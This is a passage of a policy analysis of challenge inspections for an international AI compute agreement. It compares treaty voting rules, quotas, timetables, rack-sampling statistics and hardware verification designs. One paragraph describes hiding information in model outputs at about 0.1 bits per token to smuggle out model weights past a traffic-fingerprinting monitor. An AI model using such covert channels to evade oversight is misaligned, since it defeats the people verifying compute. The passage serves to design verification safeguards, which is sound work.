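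The drawback of asking a question is that it warns a state that is cheating. Ten days would be ample time to empty State B's hall, and even 72 hours might be enough to remove the most revealing equipment. MIRI's *Article X* gives a state 24 hours to open a site, during which officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave it. These measures are a serious intrusion, and hard to justify for a question that rests on a 3% suspicion.

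The steps should therefore not be compulsory in every case. The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties both encourage states to seek clarification first but let them request an inspection at once. The US commentary *Article IV* stresses this right for the test ban. Under the test-ban treaty, preparations for an inspection also continue while the suspected state writes its answer. An AI agreement could do the same if the evidence already met the standard for an inspection and the hardware was easy to move. State B would still have a chance to explain itself, but inspectors would be on their way before its answer arrived.

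## Who authorises an inspection, and on whose evidence

After the requesting state presents its evidence about the hypothetical hall in State B, somebody has to decide whether that evidence meets the agreed standard. If a council decides, the voting rule matters most when members disagree or would rather not take sides.

### What happens when a council is divided

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection requested by another state goes ahead unless the OPCW's council votes to stop it. The council has 41 members, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*, and stopping an inspection takes three quarters of them, or 31 votes. Article IX gives the council 12 hours to decide and excludes both the requesting and the inspected state from the decision. A member that abstains, or whose government sends no instructions in time, has the same effect as one that votes to let the inspection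 proceed. If both states sit on the council, only 39 members can vote, so the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them don't vote to stop it.

The test-ban treaty, by contrast, requires at least 30 of its council's 51 members to vote for an inspection within 96 hours of the request, according to the text published by FAS. The requesting state and the state to be inspected may speak but not vote, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the approval. The inspection then continues unless a majority of the whole council votes to end it, according to the copy published by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation.

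The table applies four rules to a council of 41, so the test-ban treaty's 30 votes out of 51 become 25 out of 41. One column uses invented votes and the other uses a real vote from 2020. In that vote, the OPCW's council adopted a decision on Syria's chemical weapons by 29 votes to 3 with 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The vote shows how governments split over a serious accusation, though it was not about an inspection.

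| Rule | 29 for, 3 against, 9 abstaining | 15 for, 14 against, 12 abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Visit unless 31 object (chemical weapons) | Visit | Visit |
| 25 must approve (test ban, rescaled) | Visit | No visit |
| 21 must approve (simple majority) | Visit | No visit |
| Consensus | No visit | No visit |

The chemical weapons rule leads to more needless visits than the test-ban rule, but fewer missed breaches. A government that considers a missed breach nine times as harmful as a needless visit, as in the earlier example, should prefer the chemical weapons rule. That rule is also faster, which is another reason to copy it for AI hardware. Four days of deliberation do limited harm after an underground nuclear explosion, because the explosion leaves a cavity that nobody can remove, but State B could empty its hall in that time.

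### Two versions of MIRI's Article X

MIRI's researchers have published two versions of their inspection clause, with different voting rules. In the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Article X* sets out this procedure:

1. A party requests an inspection, or the treaty agency's own analysts raise a suspicion from the intelligence and tips they have collected.
2. The agency's Executive Council considers the information. It can ask any country for more, propose an inspection or drop the case.
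3. A majority of the council must approve the inspection.
4. The inspected state must open the site within 24 hours of the agency's call.
5. The agency sends inspectors whom both the inspected and the requesting state have approved, using lists prepared in advance.
6. The inspectors report to the council only what is relevant to the treaty.

The agency may carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year on any party's territory.

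The procedure has some gaps. The council has no deadline for its vote, and the 24 hours start only after it votes, so a council that argued for two weeks would give State B two weeks' warning. State B could also reject every inspector on the list unless the treaty made it accept a minimum number. The article doesn't bar the accused state from voting. A majority of the council can change the limit of 20, so the limit offers little protection to a state with few allies there.

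In the other version, the agreement by Scher and colleagues, an inspection needs consensus on a council that initially consists of the United States and China. Either could therefore veto a visit to its own territory or to an ally's. Majority voting would not remove that veto while the council has two members, because a majority of two is two. Scher and colleagues say that the arrangement reflects who holds power in AI, and they expect both countries to keep verifying compliance independently. The arrangement may be necessary to get the two to join. But the treaty's inspections could then settle a suspicion about State B, and could settle one that the United States and China have about each other only if the accused country consented.

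### Why treaties limit the number of visits

A yearly quota limits how much unwanted visits can harm an inspected state. It also discourages frivolous requests, because each one uses up a visit. A quota can replace a vote. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's declared sites without anyone's approval. MIRI's draft protects the inspected state with both a vote and a quota.

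The best-known dispute over a quota came during the test-ban talks. In August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year in reply to an American suggestion of 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Arms Control Association reports that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter to President Kennedy in December 1962. By early 1963 he was offering three a year, while the United States wanted seven.

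In the nuclear test-ban talks, inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the number of inspections each side proposed was a political judgment, as Daley explains in War on the Rocks. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, looked for a formula that would let both sides keep the number of inspections they had proposed. About three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, two remote areas with few military secrets. In his *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, he proposed 15 inspections over five years anywhere in the Soviet Union, plus 10 in the Kuriles alone. The countrywide inspections would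 average three a year, as Khrushchev had offered. Moscow feared that the Americans would use up all their visits in one year and then break the treaty, so Wiesner added yearly limits of four countrywide inspections and three in the Kuriles. The United States could then make up to seven visits in a year, the number it had asked for.

The proposal did not produce a deal. The treaty signed in August 1963 left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains.

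An AI agreement could borrow both of Wiesner's ideas. It could allow extra visits to commercial halls with no military tenants, where inspectors would see fewer secrets. It could also replace a quota of 20 visits a year with one of 100 over five years, with at most, say, 40 in any one year. Inspectors could then make more visits at the start, when states would be looking for hardware hidden before the agreement.

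### Choosing among 26 flagged buildings

The satellite search in the earlier example flagged about 26 of 500 buildings, and had a 90% chance of flagging the one that hid a cluster. If inspectors drew 20 of the 26 by lot, their chance of visiting the guilty building would be

0.9 × 20/26 ≈ 69%

At least 19 of those visits would be needless, and none would be left for a tip later in the year.

Inspectors would do better to check all 26 buildings remotely first. The second check in the earlier example left about two buildings, and visiting both would give an 81% chance of reaching the cluster. Those two visits would be more effective than 20 random ones, so the quality of the remote checks matters more than the limit of 20 visits.

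If too many buildings still qualified, inspectors could rank them by the probability and amount of illicit compute. They should visit a building with a 20% chance of holding 20,000 H100e (an expected 4,000) before one with a 39% chance of holding 2,000 (an expected 780). They should also consider how quickly each site could be emptied.

A cheating state that knows the method can try to exploit a strict ranking by making its hall look like one of the 24 buildings that the second check cleared. Visiting four of those at random each year would give each building a one-in-six chance of a visit that year and about a 60% chance over five years. That would leave fourteen visits for tips. The random visits would need their own clause, since a single satellite flag is hardly "credible information" under MIRI's draft.

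A state can also waste the quota on purpose. State B could put large cooling units on empty warehouses to attract inspections, or an ally could request pointless visits in January. An agreement could choose not to count visits to deliberate decoys against the quota, and could reserve some of the quota for each group of requesting states. It should probably also scale the quota to the size of the country, because 20 visits can cover a much larger share of the sites in a state with five large data centers than in one with hundreds.

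### Why nobody has requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection

The chemical weapons rule makes challenge inspections easy to approve, but no state had requested one by October 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The OPCW had by then carried out 4,891 industry inspections under the Convention, which took effect in 1997.

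One reason is that states used other procedures. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that they asked for ad hoc missions instead, including in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain. A government that invites a mission to investigate an attack on its own territory does not have to demand access to another state's buildings.

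Other cases are harder to explain this way. In the Convention's first years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it, but never requested an inspection. In April 2018 a US-led coalition bombed sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 paper by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, researchers connected with Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, offers an explanation: states historically do not invoke challenge inspections against a violator with a great power as its patron. Syria, which Russia supported, fits this pattern. But Russia could not have blocked an inspection alone, since that takes 31 council votes. If the explanation is right, patrons must deter accusers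 by means outside the council, such as trade or military pressure. Syria is also an imperfect test because OPCW teams were already working there, so a challenge inspection would have added less than elsewhere. An accuser also has reason to hesitate because it may have to reveal its evidence and will look foolish if inspectors find nothing.

The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members of the Convention to set a precedent. An AI agreement could avoid the problem by making visits common from the start.

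### Inspections without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose inspections that don't depend on one state accusing another. They started from a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and used inspectors from an institution 4.9% of the time, compared with 47.4% for multilateral treaties. Mutual visits are hard to organise among a hundred states, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

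These figures come from a two-day research event and show what states agreed to, not necessarily what worked. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also report that all ten clauses protecting national technical means from interference are in bilateral treaties, and that such a clause in a multilateral AI treaty would therefore be new. This looks doubtful, because the test-ban treaty is multilateral and contains one.

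One proposal is for a new organisation whose monitoring network would collect power-grid data, chip export records and patterns of cloud use. An anomaly in the data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another.

This would help with powerful patrons, but a trigger with many false alarms would waste inspections. The satellite search would have set off about 26 inspections, more than MIRI's draft allows in a year, to find at most one cluster. A single anomaly should therefore lead only to a question, like a single satellite flag in the earlier example. A cheating state could also stay just below a known trigger. If anomalies counted only above 10 MW, State B could fill its hall with newer chips that need about 9 MW before cooling. Much of the data would also come from the suspected state's own utilities or from operators who volunteer it,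 which the owner of a hidden cluster will not do.

The test-ban treaty provides for 337 monitoring facilities, yet an inspection still requires a state's request and 30 votes. This suggests how far governments may be willing to go in delegating the decision to inspect. MIRI's *Article X* goes a little further by letting the agency's analysts start a case themselves, but the council still votes.

### Using evidence from intelligence services

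Some of the best evidence about hidden clusters will come from intelligence services, which share it reluctantly. Under the common "third party rule", recipients may not pass intelligence on without the originator's permission. Services do share some of it with inspectors, though. Scher and colleagues mention the satellite images and documents that states gave the IAEA about Iran's undeclared enrichment, and the intelligence that led the agency to seek a special inspection in North Korea.

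The simplest way to protect an informant is to leave him out of the request. The requesting state could do this in State B's case, because the satellite images and the missing chips together gave a 25% probability of a breach, already above the 10% bar. If it needed his report, it could tell State B only what it suspects and where. Even a date could identify him, because perhaps only 30 people know about the hall and only three of them worked that night. A few analysts with security clearance could read the full report and tell the council how reliable they think it is.

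The agreement by Scher and colleagues would make this kind of protection difficult. Its technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If a French agency reported what its source had seen in a Chinese data hall, China would receive the report. The same article protects whistleblowers' identities and allows anonymous reports, but a report's details can identify its author. Governments would probably withhold their best evidence about the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

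Secrecy also makes fabrication harder to detect. Analysts should ask for original files, because they cannot check a summary for signs of forgery. They should also check whether two intelligence services are relying on the same informant, and compare details with records that a forger could not have changed. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents about an alleged Iraqi uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. It had compared their format and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government.

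The accused state may be the only one able to expose a forgery, which is a good reason to hear it before the council votes. Under the test-ban treaty, the head of the organisation must forward a request to the accused state within six hours and immediately ask for an explanation. The state has 72 hours to reply, and the council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. If each step takes as long as the treaty permits, the council has 18 hours to consider the answer. The chemical weapons treaty guarantees no such hearing in an urgent case. An accused state may learn of the request 12 hours before inspectors arrive, and can respond in the review afterwards. An AI agreement that sends inspectors before the state has answered could let the council recall them if the answer is convincing.

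### A commission, a secretariat or a trigger

An inspection could be authorised by a bilateral commission in which both sides must agree, an international secretariat overseen by a council, or an automatic trigger, but each would fail in a different way.

| | Bilateral commission | Secretariat and council | Automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Quick if both agree, otherwise endless | 12 to 96 hours in existing treaties | Almost immediate |
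| **Abuse** | The accused side refuses every request | Rivals request visits to learn secrets; blocs protect friends | States create decoys or stay below the trigger |
| **Capture** | Each government controls half the votes | Powerful states and companies put pressure on staff | Whoever sets the trigger or supplies the data controls the result |

Pressure on secretariats is a real danger. In March 2026 Russia's envoy to the OPCW called for an immediate end to the work of the team that determines who carried out chemical attacks, according to TASS's *Russia calls for ending activities of OPCW Investigation and Identification Team*. AI companies could have influence too, because an inspector who hopes to work for one has a reason not to upset it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading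 AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

A secretariat can also lose time after a quick decision if states have not arranged for its inspectors to enter. At the end of May 2025, 51 of the Convention's 193 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country, and about a quarter had not arranged the required two-year visas. An AI agreement should require each state to make such arrangements before it receives any of the agreement's benefits.

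The United States and China could each grant the other a small quota of visits that need no vote, as under New START, but include undeclared sites. Each could answer a frivolous visit with one of its own, which would discourage abuse better than a commission that either side can block. For other countries, a council using the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule would be faster and harder for one powerful state to obstruct. Triggers could open inquiries in both systems. The United States and China might begin with three visits a year each, and if they used them every year, a visit would no longer amount to an accusation.

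## Carrying out the inspection

If the visit to State B's hall goes ahead, inspectors have to arrive before State B can empty it, check enough hardware to settle the suspicion, and see as little else as possible. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for all three.

### From notice to entry

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the timetable. The hours below are the latest times the rules allow, counted from the team's arrival at the agreed point of entry, usually an airport.

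| Hour | Step |
|---|---|
| −12 | The inspected state learns which site the team wants to see |
| 0 | The team arrives in the country |
| 12 | The inspected state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 | It accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 | The team reaches the perimeter and begins its own exit checks |
| 108 | The team gets inside |
| 192 | The inspection ends, 84 hours after entry, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it |

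State B would therefore have 24 hours after the notice before anyone had to record what left the hall, 48 hours before inspectors reached the fence, and up to five days before they went in. Inspections of declared chemical plants move much faster. The team must reach the fence within 24 hours of landing, and at most of these plants the briefing before entry is limited to three hours. A hidden hall would be undeclared, so State B would get the slower timetable at the kind of site where speed matters most.

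Much of the delay comes from arguments about the perimeter, the line around the area to inspect. The requesting state draws it at least 10 metres outside any building, and it may not cut through an existing security fence. State B can propose a different line if it encloses the whole requested area. If 72 hours of talks at the site produce no agreement, State B's line becomes final, but State B must still give access inside the requested perimeter. Inspectors may also work in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. A requesting state would be wise to include the loading docks, the substation and any nearby warehouse, because inspectors could not otherwise reach servers moved 100 metres away.

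The inspection team may not include citizens of the requesting state or State B. The requesting state can send an observer, who may call that state's embassy and advise the inspectors, but State B decides how much of the site the observer sees.

### What State B could move or erase

If the hall contains 1,000 servers with eight B200s each, and two people need 20 minutes to disconnect a server and load it onto a truck, 20 pairs could clear the hall in about 17 hours. They would finish seven hours before State B had to start recording departures. The 20 minutes is a guess, and liquid cooling or a shortage of trucks would slow the work, but a determined state would clearly have enough time to empty the hall under the chemical timetable.

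Data can be destroyed or altered even faster. If State B's disks are encrypted, it can make them unreadable within seconds by deleting the keys, and an administrator can edit usage logs from a desk.

The Convention's exit checks would also miss small items. Inspectors may look into commercial vehicles that leave the site, but they may not search people or private cars, so a technician could leave with a bag of hard disks, or a few AI chips at a time. MIRI's draft treaty closes this gap by allowing officials to inspect people as well as vehicles.

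If State B removed the chips, some evidence would remain, because it could not also remove a 30 MW power connection, a cooling plant and several kilometres of cable trays over a weekend. At a chemical plant, inspectors can take air, soil and wipe samples, which may reveal a substance that is no longer there. Chips leave no such residue, so inspectors would have to work out from the building what it was designed to power and cool.

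An AI agreement could tighten the timetable without requiring inspectors to travel faster, by obliging the inspected state to start recording departures and preserve all logs as soon as it receives the notice. State B might ignore that duty, but the requesting state could point its satellites at the loading docks before filing the request. If the images showed trucks leaving that State B had not recorded, that would be a breach regardless of what the trucks carried.

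### Access inside the building

Under managed access, the two sides negotiate what inspectors may see and do in each part of the site. State B would have to allow as much access as it could, but it could take the measures needed to protect national security, as long as it did not use them to conceal a breach. Wherever it restricted access, it would have to make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

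The annex to the Convention gives examples of what a host may do:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover sensitive equipment, including computers
- log off computer systems and switch off displays
- let inspectors choose a certain number or percentage of buildings to enter, instead of opening them all
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

These measures suit a chemical plant, where the computers are incidental. In a data hall, covering the computers and logging them off would hide most of the evidence. The host does have to show that a covered object is unrelated to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. But an inspector in the doorway cannot tell a rack of AI servers from a rack of ordinary ones. An AI agreement should therefore state what the host may never cover. A reasonable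 minimum would be enough of each server for inspectors to identify and count its chips. The host could still hide screens, customers' names and unrelated rooms.

### Three questions and the checks that answer them

Inspectors could ask whether the hall contains AI chips, how many there are, and what they have been used for. Each question takes more access to answer than the one before. To check compliance with a duty to register clusters, inspectors need to answer only the first two.

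| Question | Check | What it can prove | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there AI chips? | Walking through the hall | Equipment of a recognisable type is present | Decoys near the door, false labels |
| | Opening a server | This machine contains AI chips | The next machine may be different |
| How many? | Power and cooling capacity | The most hardware the hall could run | The limit depends heavily on the type of chip |
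| | Signed replies from chips | At least this many chips answered | Chips that are switched off stay silent, and copied keys can answer from elsewhere |
| | Test workload | The hall has at least this much computing power | The operator can hold chips back |
| What have they done? | Usage logs | What the operator recorded | The operator can edit or delete them |
| | Power history | When the hall was busy | Different kinds of work can draw similar power |
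| | Re-running a recorded job | The recorded program and data give the recorded result | Other jobs may be missing from the record |

How closely inspectors should look at each machine depends on what they suspect. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes four levels of inspection. A visual inspection is quick and could cover most of a data center. Opening a server interrupts its work but can reveal undeclared parts, such as extra hard drives. X-rays can show where a component differs from its official design. At the fourth level, a laboratory takes the hardware apart, which destroys it. The author is unsure whether even this would favour the inspectors over a state that can tamper with its supply chain. For State B, opening servers would normally be enough, because AI chips are large parts with recognisable markings. X-rays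 and laboratory analysis matter more at declared sites, where a state might hide a tiny transmitter inside an approved machine.

A test workload is a calculation of known size that inspectors bring with them. They can work out how much computing power the hall used from the time it takes to finish. They would first have to cut the hall's outside connections so that chips elsewhere could not help. The result is only a minimum for the hall's computing power, since State B could leave half its chips idle. The test is therefore poor at finding hidden chips, but it is good at showing that declared chips are still there, which an exporting state wants to know when it suspects that somebody has resold them.

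Usage is the hardest of the three to check. One approach, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting, is to add up the time that every chip spent on known jobs and see whether enough is left over for a forbidden one. Running flat out for 30 days, State B's hall would provide

20,000 × 24 × 30 = 14.4 million H100e-hours

A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the agreement by Scher and colleagues, takes about 280,000 of those hours, or 2% of the total. Logs that accounted for 98% of the month's hours would still leave room for a breach. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, the whole hall would need about 58 days to reach it, so inspectors could rule out a breach within that month without reading any logs.

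Re-running a sample of recorded jobs would make the accounts harder to falsify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that this needs a data center that both sides trust with the operator's secrets, which it calls a tall order. It also says work is hard to classify from power use alone when a well-funded state is trying to deceive the inspectors. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could record how known jobs behave on those machines.

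### How many racks to open

Inspectors rarely have time to open everything. Suppose State B says that its hall contains 1,000 racks of cryptocurrency-mining machines, but 50 of them actually hold AI servers. If inspectors open *n* racks chosen at random, the chance that they miss all 50 is

950/1,000 × 949/999 × 948/998 × … (*n* factors)

Checking 57 racks gives a just over 95% chance of finding at least one AI rack. MIRI uses a simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, where *p* is the share of racks that differ from the declaration and *n* is the number of racks checked. It gives 59 because it does not account for inspectors never opening the same rack twice.

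The number rises steeply when there is less to find. The table assumes that each AI rack holds four servers of eight B200s, or 80 H100e in total.

| AI racks among the 1,000 | Hidden capacity (H100e) | Racks to open for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20,000 | 11 |
| 125 | 10,000 | 23 |
| 50 | 4,000 | 57 |
| 10 | 800 | 258 |
| 1 | 80 | 950 |

The registration threshold therefore largely determines how long a search takes. With a threshold of 10,000 H100e, opening 23 racks would probably expose any breach in the hall. With MIRI's threshold of 16, a single rack would be a breach, and inspectors would have to open nearly all of them. If each rack took an hour, one pair of inspectors could check 57 within the Convention's 84 hours. Checking 258 in that time would require four pairs working day and night, and checking 950 would require twelve.

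These figures hold only if inspectors recognise every AI server in the racks they open. If they missed half of these servers, they would have to open about twice as many racks. The racks must also be chosen at random, and State B must not learn the choice in advance. After everyone has stopped moving hardware, the two sides could add together a secret number from each and use the sum to choose the racks.

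Sampling also makes inspections practical on a larger scale. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to physically inspect all of the world's AI chips frequently. They would have inspectors check each data center fully at the start, do smaller checks after repairs or a challenge, and make random visits.

### What existing equipment can do

Harack and colleagues are fairly confident that inspectors can count hardware. Inspectors can use existing methods, many from nuclear arms control, to confirm a building's design and the identity, arrangement and connections of its machines. Cameras and checks at the doors can then show that nothing has changed. The researchers rate rules about what a data center computes as unverifiable today, but expect that five years of serious effort could make them verifiable, and propose two ways to do so.

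One approach would rely on confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips, including Nvidia's H100 generation and its successor. It hides data even from the machine's owner and lets the chip sign a statement about which program it ran. This approach needs no new AI chips, but researchers have extracted the signing keys from comparable processors. The other approach would place new recording devices on the network cables. These could use simpler chips than the AI processors they monitor, and Harack and colleagues think developers might build and install them within months, whereas new features inside AI chips would take years to spread. Both approaches require a neutral data center, jointly built and guarded, that can test the operator's data without showing it to either side.

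The five-year forecast is the authors' judgement, and it depends on governments wanting the result. It also assumes that the operator lets inspectors install equipment before the work begins, but nobody would have installed any in State B's hall. The inspectors could count the hall's chips with today's methods but would learn little about last month's computations unless State B had kept accurate records.

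### Recording traffic without reading it

A design published in April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, works out the network approach in more detail. It records everything that enters or leaves a cluster while keeping the content from the inspectors:

1. A device on every outside connection computes hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it.
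2. The inspecting side receives only the hashes. An optical splitter, a simple part that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of this signal, so the operator can check that nothing else is going out.
3. The operator stores the original data.
4. Later, the inspecting side picks some of the hashes, and the operator has to deliver the matching data to a secure facility. The facility compares the data with the jobs that the operator declared, without showing it to the inspectors.

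The operator might hide results in ordinary outgoing traffic, for instance in the spare fields of a packet or in the timing between packets. The device therefore overwrites the spare fields with random numbers that both sides generate together and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Each side uses its own equipment to check the other's, so they don't have to agree on a processor that both trust.

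The authors expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Nobody has tested the complete system yet, and the authors acknowledge some large gaps. The design works only if the cluster has no other way to communicate, so somebody has to guard the building to ensure this. The design makes it harder to get the results of a secret computation out of the hall, but it does not directly prevent the computation, and it does not limit hidden messages coming in.

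The biggest leak is through the answers AI models send to customers. Even if a verifier recalculates them, small differences between runs make it possible to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token, the unit of text a model produces. In the worst case, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The authors think making the calculations exactly repeatable could prevent most of this leakage.

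The design also does not cover undeclared hardware. It could monitor State B's hall after an inspection had added the hall to the register, but it could not help anyone find the hall or reconstruct what had happened there before then.

### Protecting what inspectors should not learn

Harack and colleagues doubt that an inspector walking through a data center would see anything highly sensitive. With the naked eye, he would see the layout, the machines and the connections between them, which are what he came to check. They point out that the missile inspections of the 1980s took place at much more sensitive sites. AI companies may disagree, because they keep those connections secret. If inspectors only need a count, the host could cover the cabling and leave the servers visible. But to check whether several groups of chips form one cluster, inspectors would need to see at least some of the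 connections.

An instrument can reveal less than a human inspector would. Suppose a scanner reads the serial number of every chip but displays only whether the total exceeds the registration threshold. State B would worry that the scanner secretly stored the serial numbers, and the inspectors would worry that State B had rigged it. The inspectors could bring several identical scanners, pick one at random to use and let State B take another apart. The scanner should use simple, old-fashioned chips because, as Harack and colleagues explain, no known method can check the billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it.

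Even yes-or-no answers leak information if inspectors can ask enough questions. By asking whether there are more than 10,000 chips, then more than 15,000, and so on, they could find the exact number in any hall of up to 130,000 chips with 17 questions. An agreement should fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors can repeat them. This applies Daley's idea of filterability, that monitoring should reveal whether a party is complying and nothing else.

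### Military sites

A data hall inside a military base is the hardest to inspect, because the route to it may pass aircraft or command posts, its location may be secret, and its chips may be running the armed forces' own systems. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI hardware away from other sensitive equipment, which would make later inspections easier. But a state that wanted to hide a cluster would have reason to put it near such equipment.

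Remote monitoring could reveal the location of a secret military site. If a sensor there records a sharp sound and the exact time, an adversary who knows when and where the sound began can work out how far away the sensor is, and several such recordings could be enough to locate the site. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centers built in containers, which inspectors could check and keep monitoring after the armed forces had moved them to undisclosed places. This might allow a military to declare its chips without revealing where they are, but it would not help with a building that the military had never declared.

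If State B's hall were on a military base, inspectors would probably be limited to counting hardware. State B could drive them there in a closed vehicle, cover everything along the route and admit two of them to the hall. They could open 23 racks without seeing any workloads. If State B allowed only a view from the doorway, they could not rule out a cluster and should say so in their report.

### The report and its possible findings

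Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their headquarters, and it goes to the requesting state, the inspected state and the Executive Council. The inspected state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the inspectors to leave out unrelated secrets. The final report is due within 30 days of the inspection and must describe what the inspectors found, how much access they got and whether that access was enough to do their job.

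An AI agreement could allow three findings. The table assumes a registration threshold of 10,000 H100e.

| Finding | Evidence required | What it could look like in State B |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | Identified AI chips above the threshold, missing from the register | 1,000 unregistered servers, with eight B200s in each one opened |
| No breach found | Access to every space that could hold a cluster above the threshold, a large enough random sample, and no unexplained removals | Mining machines in every rack opened, and power use that matches them |
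| Unresolved | Neither of the above | 250 empty racks with power and cooling still connected |

Inspectors could find a breach by opening a random sample of the 1,000 servers. If they opened 57 and found eight B200s in each, they could be 95% confident that at least 951 of the servers contained eight. Those 951 would amount to about 19,000 H100e, nearly twice the threshold. Inspectors should still open more servers if they have time, because a one-in-twenty chance of error is too high for an accusation against a state. They would also have to check the hall against the current register, in case State B had declared it under another name or address.

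A finding of "no breach found" would apply only to this site on these dates. A sample of 23 racks with nothing suspicious would support the finding at the 95% level, provided State B could not have emptied the hall first. To check this, the inspectors would need the exit records, satellite images from before their arrival, and an explanation for any power or cooling capacity that the mining machines did not use.

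The 250 empty racks could have held the whole suspected cluster. State B might say that it built them for an expansion and was waiting for more mining machines. Purchase orders from before the notice would support that explanation, while scratches and dust marks from recently removed equipment would count against it. If the inspectors find neither, they should report the case as unresolved and list the missing evidence, such as the exit records for the first 24 hours.

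## What to do when access is refused or nothing is found

State B may keep the inspectors out, or it may let them in and they find nothing. Either outcome should change other governments' estimate of the chance that State B has a hidden cluster, but neither proves that it does or doesn't. Governments faced the same uncertainty in two earlier disputes over North Korea, one over a Chinese cargo ship and one over Iraq.

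### North Korea's refusal in 1993

The IAEA had unusually good evidence when it asked to visit two undeclared sites in North Korea. The country had declared a small amount of plutonium from one round of reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Laboratory analysis of samples contradicted this. Some of the waste pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and the declared plutonium should have left other waste that inspectors had not seen. Hans Blix, the agency's head, told the Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were like two gloves that didn't match (IAEA, 1993).

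Satellite images suggested two sites where the missing waste might be. When two IAEA officials visited one of them in September 1992, their hosts told them the building had a single storey, but images taken during its construction showed a lower storey, apparently designed for nuclear waste, which landscaping now hid. At the other site, North Korea was covering what looked like a waste store with earth and planting trees on top.

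Blix first asked for an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept than a special inspection. He formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. North Korea replied that both sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work. Blix held that a military label could not rule out an inspection when there was evidence of nuclear activity, but he offered arrangements to protect military secrets. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council.

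The board did not have to prove that North Korea had hidden plutonium, because denying access was itself a breach. But the finding did not get the inspectors in. In May 1993 the Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but in August it let inspectors do only part of their work at its declared facilities, according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993). In early 1994 it agreed to inspections of its seven declared sites but not of the two suspected ones, which returned the dispute to where it had been a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Agrees to Inspection of 7 Nuclear Sites*. The IAEA never got its samples, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

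The members of an AI agreement should expect a state under pressure to bargain with access it has already granted. If they demand to see one hidden data hall, inspectors could lose access to the declared ones.

### How much a refusal proves

In the invented case, the satellite images and the cloud company's missing chips put the probability that State B's hall is in breach at 25%, without counting the informant. The exact odds were 16 to 49. Suppose that a guilty state would refuse a visit 90% of the time and an innocent one 30% of the time. A refusal is then three times as likely from a guilty state, and the odds become

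3 × 16 to 49 = 48 to 49

The refusal nearly doubles the probability that State B is guilty, to about 49%, but State B is still about as likely to be innocent as guilty.

Innocent states have many reasons to refuse. The data centre may run work for the defence ministry, or a local court may not grant a warrant. The government may fear that opening this building will lead to a request to inspect a more sensitive one. It may be hiding something unrelated, such as a breach of sanctions. It may have exaggerated its strength and not want a rival to see a half-empty data centre. Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s partly to protect Saddam Hussein's life.

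A state's explanation for refusing is usually weak evidence. In a statement published by the IAEA, North Korea accused the United States and the agency's staff of using the inspection agreement as leverage to strangle its political system. A government might say this because it has hostile neighbours and believes it, or because it is guilty and wants an excuse.

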